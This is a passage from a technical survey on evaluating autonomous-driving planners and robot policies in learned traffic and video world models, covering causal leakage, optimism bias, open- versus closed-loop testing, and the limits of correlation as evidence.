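path set: p(e | do(a)) = ∏ q(e_t | past)

where "do" is the notation that causal inference uses for setting a value instead of observing it. When the path is only observed, the factor π_h gives extra weight to futures in which a human would have chosen to drive that way, and these are mostly futures in which the others had made room. Setting the path removes that factor, because the new controller drives the path regardless. A simulator that obeys Waymo's rule gets this right automatically if engineers fix the car's path and run q forward one step at a time.

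Tang and colleagues demonstrate the effect with two simulated cars heading for the same point, each 15 m away. The human's car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s, so the robot would normally give way. Instead it accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. When they treated the robot's path as evidence, they predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When they simulated the robot actually driving this path, using 10,000 trials, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise began to brake much later than predicted. Both calculations used the same driver rule, so the difference came from treating the robot's path as evidence instead of simulating the robot driving it.

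Tang and colleagues then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a published prediction model, using nuScenes, a dataset of real driving recordings. The model receives the test car's next six seconds step by step, which is harmless, and also as a summary of the whole path, which lets its earliest predictions use the car's later moves. They scored three versions on how improbable they made the recorded paths, with lower scores being better. The version without the car's future scored 1.86 and the full model 1.61, a gain of 13.4%. With the summary blocked, the score was 1.77, a gain of 4.8%. Almost two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information that no driver could have had. The average distance error of the best prediction, a more familiar measure, would not have revealed the problem, because it was 1.61 m with or without the summary.

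Tang and colleagues tested for such leaks directly by measuring how much each part of the car's path contributed to predictions for the first two seconds. The parts after two seconds should contribute nothing, because nobody can react to a move before it happens. In the full model, these later parts supplied over a third of the total on average, though this varied widely between scenes. With the summary blocked, their share fell to almost zero. This check is necessary because the leaking model will always score higher for accuracy on recordings. The recorded drivers were responding to one another, so their later moves carry information about what the others had already done.

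Even a model without this leak can learn the wrong reaction. If the recordings leave out indicator lights, some followers will slow down in response to a signal that is missing from q's data, at about the time the car drifts towards the lane marking. q may then learn that drifting alone makes people slow down. The simulated traffic would then make room for a controller that drifts without signalling, when real drivers might not.

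### Planners in three kinds of traffic

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, measured how much the choice of traffic changes the verdict on a controller. They connected SMART to nuPlan and tested existing planners on 1,090 scenes of 15 seconds each. A planner gets up to 100 points per scene for progress, comfort and keeping a safe time gap, and none if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. These are some of the average scores. The replay column comes from earlier publications:

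| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | rules | 76 | 77 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 93 | 89 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Recorded human path | none | 94 | 80 | 76 |

PlanTF beats the simple IDM planner by 9 points in replayed traffic but trails it by 5 in SMART traffic. The Diffusion Planner's lead over IDM shrinks from 14 points to 1. Replay probably inflates the scores of planners that imitate people, because they tend to stay close to the recorded path, where replayed traffic is still plausible. *CaRL* (2025) likewise reports that imitation planners have trouble switching from the unresponsive traffic in their training data to traffic that reacts.

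The last row is the merge example with the roles exchanged. The recorded human's path is now fixed, so the replayed human can't respond once the surrounding cars react and depart from the recording. The row is therefore not evidence that people drive badly.

The scores change most in crowded lane changes. The score of CaRL, which was trained in IDM traffic, falls from 66 with IDM to 29 with SMART, and two imitation planners fall from 61 to 0. However, there were only ten such scenes, made by adding cars to real ones. SMART was therefore probably also working outside its training data, so a low score could be due to either the planner or SMART.

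Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic overestimates how well planners drive. The scores differ, but the conclusion holds only if SMART reacts more like real drivers than IDM does. As evidence, they report that SMART stays within 0.75 m of the recordings on average, compared with 9.6 m for IDM, and scores higher on realism, 0.76 against 0.62. Both figures measure imitation, which Zhang and colleagues' results show can be a poor guide to reactions. The study doesn't include runs among real drivers. It also always uses SMART's most probable movement, so each scene has a single version of the traffic and an unusually aggressive driver may never appear.

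Until such runs exist, engineers can at least check whether a result holds under a different traffic model. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in all three kinds of traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces IDM with a different learned model, based on diffusion, which could serve as a further comparison. If one planner outperforms another in SMART traffic but does worse in nuPlan-R, their ranking depends more on the traffic model than on the planners themselves.

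### When every new controller changes the traffic

Safety margins set by conformal prediction have what Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem, as in the earlier example of the car and the pedestrian. Recalculating the margin after every change doesn't always lead to a stable value. Suppose a car needs a margin of 1 m if nobody responds to it, and each metre of margin adds half a metre to the error in predicting other drivers' paths. Starting from 1 m, the recalculated margins are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 m, and they approach 2 m. If each metre of margin instead adds 1.2 m of error, the margins are 2.2 and 3.64 m, and they keep growing until the car can't move. *Who Moved My Distribution?* models this kind of shift and derives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges.

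The allowance that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make for each update also depends on how strongly other people respond to a change in the car's commands. Engineers can easily estimate this with a traffic model that satisfies the factorisation rule, by changing the commands, rerunning the same scene and measuring how far everyone else's path moves. But if the simulated drivers respond less than real ones, the allowance will be too small and the guarantee may fail without any warning in the simulation. It is safer to use simulated traffic to choose among candidate controllers, and to take the limit on people's responses from road tests in which the car's behaviour changes in small steps.

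## Testing robot policies inside learned video models

The learned traffic models predict where cars and pedestrians will be. A short list of positions can't describe the scene when a robot arm folds a cloth or picks up a cup, so researchers have begun to train video models that predict the robot's camera images from its actions. In the taxiing and braking cases, engineers kept the equations of motion and used a learned model only for the images. A video model replaces both the equations and the image model, so it has to learn how the arm moves, how objects respond and how everything looks.

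Robotics researchers call the controller a policy. Most of the policies in this section are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the food on the plate", and output the next few arm movements.

### A policy, a video model and a judge

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, describe the method they later named WorldGym. A test run has four steps:

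1. Give the video model a first image of the scene.
2. Let the policy choose its next actions from the latest images and the instruction.
3. Let the video model generate the images that follow from those actions, and return to step 2 until the run is long enough.
4. Show some of the images to a vision-language model, which decides whether the robot completed the task.

The fourth step is necessary because generated video contains no object coordinates that a program could compare with a specification. Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and first tested it on recorded videos with known outcomes. It correctly labelled 95% of the successes in simulator videos and 81% in videos of real robots, and it rarely labelled a failure as a success.

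For their main test, they used LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, in place of the real world. They ran a policy called OpenVLA in LIBERO and in the video model, whose training data included some of OpenVLA's own runs. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, which produced much worse policies that the video model had not seen. These are the success rates:

| Policy | Tasks | In LIBERO | In the video model |
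|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| With noise 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| With noise 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The video model underestimates the success rate of the familiar policy, OpenVLA, and overestimates those of the noisy policies. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it still ranks the three noisy policies correctly. But it doesn't separate them from OpenVLA. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, OpenVLA succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the video model, where the least noisy policy succeeds 50% of the time. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the order reverses, since the 50% has a standard error of 15 points. But the video model doesn't reproduce the 58-point difference between the two policies in LIBERO.

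Two kinds of error probably combine to push scores towards the middle. Flaws in the images build up over a long run and can make a good policy fail, and the model also tends to show bad actions succeeding.

### Policies that react to generated images

Later studies report much closer agreement with real robots. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots. Each run started from the first images of a real RoboArena trial, and the policy then acted inside the video model for 30 seconds. Over 4,186 runs, the policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.970, close to the 0.976 that would result from swapping two neighbours in otherwise identical rankings of eight policies.

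The whole test took about 100 GPU-hours, or 42 runs per GPU-hour. For comparison, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenVLA on real robots in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work.

The loop in RoboWorld is closed, since the policy chooses every action based on generated images. The policies also need the positions of the arm's joints, but this part of the environment is idealised, because the software calculates the positions by assuming that the arm carries out every command exactly. A real arm would stop when it pressed against a table, but the calculated positions would keep changing.

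The judge scores each run from 0 to 5 and gives partial credit if the robot made progress before the video broke down, for example because an object vanished on contact. The correlation falls from 0.989 to 0.901 with plain success rates, and to 0.944 if Gemini 2.5 Flash replaces GPT-4o as the judge on the same 0–5 scale. The result therefore depends on the scoring method, and a 0–5 score with partial credit can't be read as a success rate.

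Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) also test policies in a closed loop with a learned model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*. They trained a small video model for each task on about 600 recordings of people playing with the robot and objects. Collecting these took one person around six hours per task. They then compared four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four real tasks with 20 starting positions each. Scores in the simulator and in the real world were strongly correlated on all four tasks.

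Ma and colleagues' benchmark, WMBench, also closes the loop, but it compares individual generated runs with real ones. Human annotators give a generated run 2 or 3 points out of 3 if it ends in the same outcome as the real run and 0 or 1 if it doesn't, with video quality determining which of the two scores it gets. Ma and colleagues assembled the scored runs from 324,000 short segments, using 20 to 30 per run.

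These scores show which common measures of video quality are useful. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the consistency of the main objects from frame to frame, but −0.45 with the consistency of the background. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly consistent background but is useless for testing a policy.

### Replaying actions from the real world

The video model that Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* seems to do as well as RoboWorld. They tested it with six RoboArena policies on 90 sessions in which all six had attempted the same task, for a total of 540 runs. GPT-5 judged the generated videos, and the resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.41 percentage points on average.

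However, this loop is open. The video model receives the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, then generates the rest of the video. A policy normally chooses each group of actions after seeing the result of the previous group, so the whole sequence must come from a run outside the video model. Since Tu and colleagues compare each generated video with a video of the same policy's real run, they almost certainly replayed the actions from that run.

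Suppose a real robot moving a cup to a plate misses the cup, sees that it is still on the table, and picks it up on the second try. If the recorded actions are replayed in a video model that wrongly shows the first grasp succeeding, the arm will still open its gripper and reach for the cup it is already holding. A policy acting on the model's images would instead carry the cup to the plate. The replay shows how well the model predicts images, but not how the policy would respond to them.

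Replayed actions also reveal part of the real outcome. The second reach is evidence that the first one failed, and an arm that moves smoothly to the plate, opens and withdraws has probably succeeded. A video model that draws the arm accurately but predicts contact poorly could therefore give the judge strong clues about what really happened. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of leak when a traffic model used a car's later path to predict how others had already behaved.

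For a new policy, replay saves no work, because engineers would have to run the policy on the real robot to obtain its actions and would then already know whether it succeeded. Replay is still a good way to check the video model itself, since engineers can compare the generated images with real ones frame by frame. Jeon and colleagues use it for that purpose, with 256 recorded runs, but close the loop when they rank policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes that when the loop is closed, the same policy may choose different actions in different video models.

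### Why skilled demonstrations make a flattering environment

Most robot recordings show a person or a good policy completing a task. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove that such data may not require a model to pay attention to the actions at all. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) a model's prediction of success. If the recorded action was always a = π(x), then

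h(x) = f(x, π(x))

fits every recorded outcome exactly as well as f does, even though h does not depend on the action.

For example, suppose that 1,000 recordings show a gripper closing around a cup's handle and that 980 of the attempts succeed. One model predicts success 98% of the time wherever the gripper closes. Another makes the same prediction at the handle but predicts a miss 3 cm to the left. Both models fit the recordings equally well. If engineers then connect a policy that always closes 3 cm to the left, the first model will show it lifting cups. This is the same problem as the two plants with identical recordings, except that the error is now predictably toward success, because nearly all the recorded attempts succeeded.

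The proof shows that a model can ignore the actions, but a trained model won't necessarily do so. A large model, for example, may have learned from other situations what happens when a gripper misses. The model's design also affects how closely it follows the actions. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the generated arm followed the recorded path, with higher scores being better. A model without any action input scored 0.158. Feeding in the actions through cross-attention, a common way of adding text to video models, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the intended arm positions as an image and adding that to the model's input raised it to 0.353.

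*MiraBench* (2026) calls video models' tendency to show success "optimism bias". In one of its tests, the instruction describes a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but the video model shows the robot lifting it.

Several comparisons find the same bias in success rates. In *DreamTrue* (2026), video models replayed 240 action sequences from four policies on simulated two-armed tasks. For an ordinary model, the line that best fitted the results was

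success in the model = 0.919 × true success + 0.087,

so a policy that never succeeded would score about 9%, while one that always succeeded would score about 100%. In Wang and colleagues' closed-loop tests, policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than in the real world on three of the four tasks. The judge can add to the bias. When Jeon and colleagues checked about 100 generated runs by hand, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher than human scores on the 0–5 scale, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed.

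### What failure data changed

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the bias by training models on what happens when actions go wrong. They altered successful demonstrations from some point onwards, for instance by opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. They ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot arm, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and continued training existing models on the results.

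One of these models gives each action sequence a value, and Xu and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a prediction of success. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of real failures that the model predicted to be successes fell from 80% to 30%, though repeating the training gave between 30% and 43%. The probability that it gave a random success a higher value than a random failure rose from 50%, which is chance, to 74%. However, the share of real successes that it predicted to be failures rose from 31% to 38%.

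A lower rate of false successes is not enough by itself. On a different group of tasks, the model predicted failure for almost everything, so it classified only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99% of successes as failures.

The type of failure data also matters. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures from altered demonstrations with 140 new failures of an ordinary policy. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model assigned successes values that were on average 0.124 higher than those for failures, compared with 0.014 higher after training on the policy's failures. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration matches a successful one up to the moment of the change, so the model can learn which action caused the failure. But the two sets also contained different kinds of failure, which may explain part of the gap.

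Xu and colleagues compared predicted images with recorded successes and failures of a real robot arm moving cups. When the model was trained without failure data, 27 of 30 predictions for failing actions looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure. Adding failure data reduced that number to 10. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the improved models rank policies better.

Tu and colleagues had no videos of what their altered actions would have caused, so they trained their model with reinforcement learning. The model generated several videos for each altered action sequence, and they rewarded those that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. They then tested the model on 100 real failed runs by estimating the robot's actions from the generated video and comparing them with the true ones. The error fell from 0.376 to 0.336. The same training without altered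 actions only reduced it to 0.374, so the alterations accounted for nearly all of the improvement. They report the correlation of 0.983 only for the final model, so it is unclear how much the failure training contributed to it.

The plausibility reward may be a weakness because it comes from another vision-language model. Ma and colleagues found that such a model's ratings of physical interaction correlated at −0.11 with human scores. Tu and colleagues use a more detailed checklist, which may work better.

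In *DreamTrue*, training on altered actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and brought the fitted line to 1.032 × true success − 0.009, close to the ideal. The actions were replayed, so this result applies to the video model, not to policies connected to it.

### A perfect ranking with wrong scores

Most of these studies summarise their results as a correlation, which can be perfect even if every score is wrong. Here are four invented policies in two invented video models:

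| Policy | Real success | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 100% | 90% |

Model 1 overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points. Model 2 overestimates the rates by 10 to 40 points and halves the differences between policies. Both have a correlation of exactly 1 with the real results, because the correlation formula subtracts each column's average and divides by its spread, which removes any constant error and any change of scale. Both models rank the policies correctly. But if a customer requires 80% success, only D is good enough, and C would also pass under both models.

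A model is calibrated if its scores match the real rates. If engineers knew that their model always scored policies 20 points too high, they could subtract 20. This may not work for a new policy, because the error can differ between policies. In Quevedo and colleagues' results, the model's scores would have to go up by about 24 points for the original OpenVLA and down by 41 for the version with the least noise.

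In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) find errors like those of Model 2 when the scene changes. They looked for small changes to an object's position, angle or size that altered a policy's success rate in a conventional simulator by at least 30 percentage points. They then tested 60 such changes in each of seven video models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the success rate changed less in the video model than in the simulator. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the simulator. Two of the video models showed a drop of 20 percentage points, one showed no change, and four showed an improvement.

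Selecting only large changes makes underestimates more likely, because an estimate has more room to fall short of a large difference than to exceed it. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in the simulator, the differences were almost the same, so the video models did miss them. An engineer who relied on these models would think the policies are much less sensitive to small changes than they are.

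### Correlations over six or eight policies

RoboWorld's correlation comes from thousands of runs but only eight policies, and the number of policies limits what it says about the next one. The standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert a correlation r to

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. For r = 0.989 and n = 8, z is 2.60 with a standard error of 0.45. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back gives a range from 0.94 to 0.998. For Tu and colleagues' six policies, the range is from 0.85 to 0.998.

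Even the lower ends are high, but the calculation assumes the policies are independent draws from a larger population, and they are often related. For example, Tu and colleagues' six policies include PG-FAST and PG-FSQ, two versions of the same base model. Policies that share a design and training data provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

The correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the video model adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The correlation is then about 20/√(20² + 4²) = 0.98. If engineers use the same model to compare versions of one policy, and the versions' real success rates have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the correlation falls to 4/√(4² + 4²) = 0.71. A high correlation on a public leaderboard, which mixes strong and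 weak policies, is therefore weak evidence that the model can pick the best of several similar versions.

*WorldFailBench* contains a harder test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues compared five policies on each of 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, calculated a correlation for each task and averaged the results. Three of the five policies are the same network trained with 100%, 50% or 20% of the data. The best video model had an average correlation of 0.597, and the other six were between −0.31 and 0.26. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave 0.942, so the policies differed consistently.

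Jeon and colleagues average about 520 runs per policy over many tasks before calculating a correlation, so errors on single tasks can cancel out. Their figure measures how well a video model identifies the better policy overall, while Zhang and colleagues' figure measures how well it does so for a particular task. The two studies also use different video models and policies, so averaging may not explain the entire gap between the figures.

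### Choosing a policy and certifying one

The closed-loop results support using a good video model to narrow down candidate policies. If one policy scores far higher than another in the model over many tasks, it is probably better on the real robot too, and the comparison takes little effort. A wrong choice at this stage wastes some time but does no harm if engineers test the remaining candidates on real hardware.

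Engineers should be more careful when testing policies that differ from the ones used to check the video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images. The risk grows if engineers train policies inside the video model or try hundreds of versions and keep the one that scores highest, since both favour policies that benefit from the model's errors.

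Jeon and colleagues also ran their policies in edited scenes, such as a spacecraft interior and a mine tunnel, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. This shows that the video model's ranking hardly changes with the surroundings. But nobody has run the policies in a real mine, and the ranking would also hardly change if the model missed the difficulties that a mine adds.

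None of this supports a safety claim for a single policy, because such a claim depends on the failure rate itself. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of real runs, and the video model shows four out of five of those failures as successes. The policy will then fail in only 1% of simulated runs, and adding more simulated runs would not correct the error. Before Xu and colleagues added failure data, their model valued about four out of five LIBERO failures as successes.

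Even Tu and colleagues' average error of 2.41 percentage points, or about two of the 90 sessions, is too large to check a requirement of at most 1% failures. The error is also a difference between totals, so a failure that the model shows as a success can cancel out a success that it shows as a failure, even though the two mistakes are not equivalent for a safety claim.

Video models are also unreliable for finding out why a policy fails. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, 66% of one policy's runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the smallest block and 16% when it put a block down. In the video model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so engineers who trusted it would have worked on placing blocks rather than grasping them.
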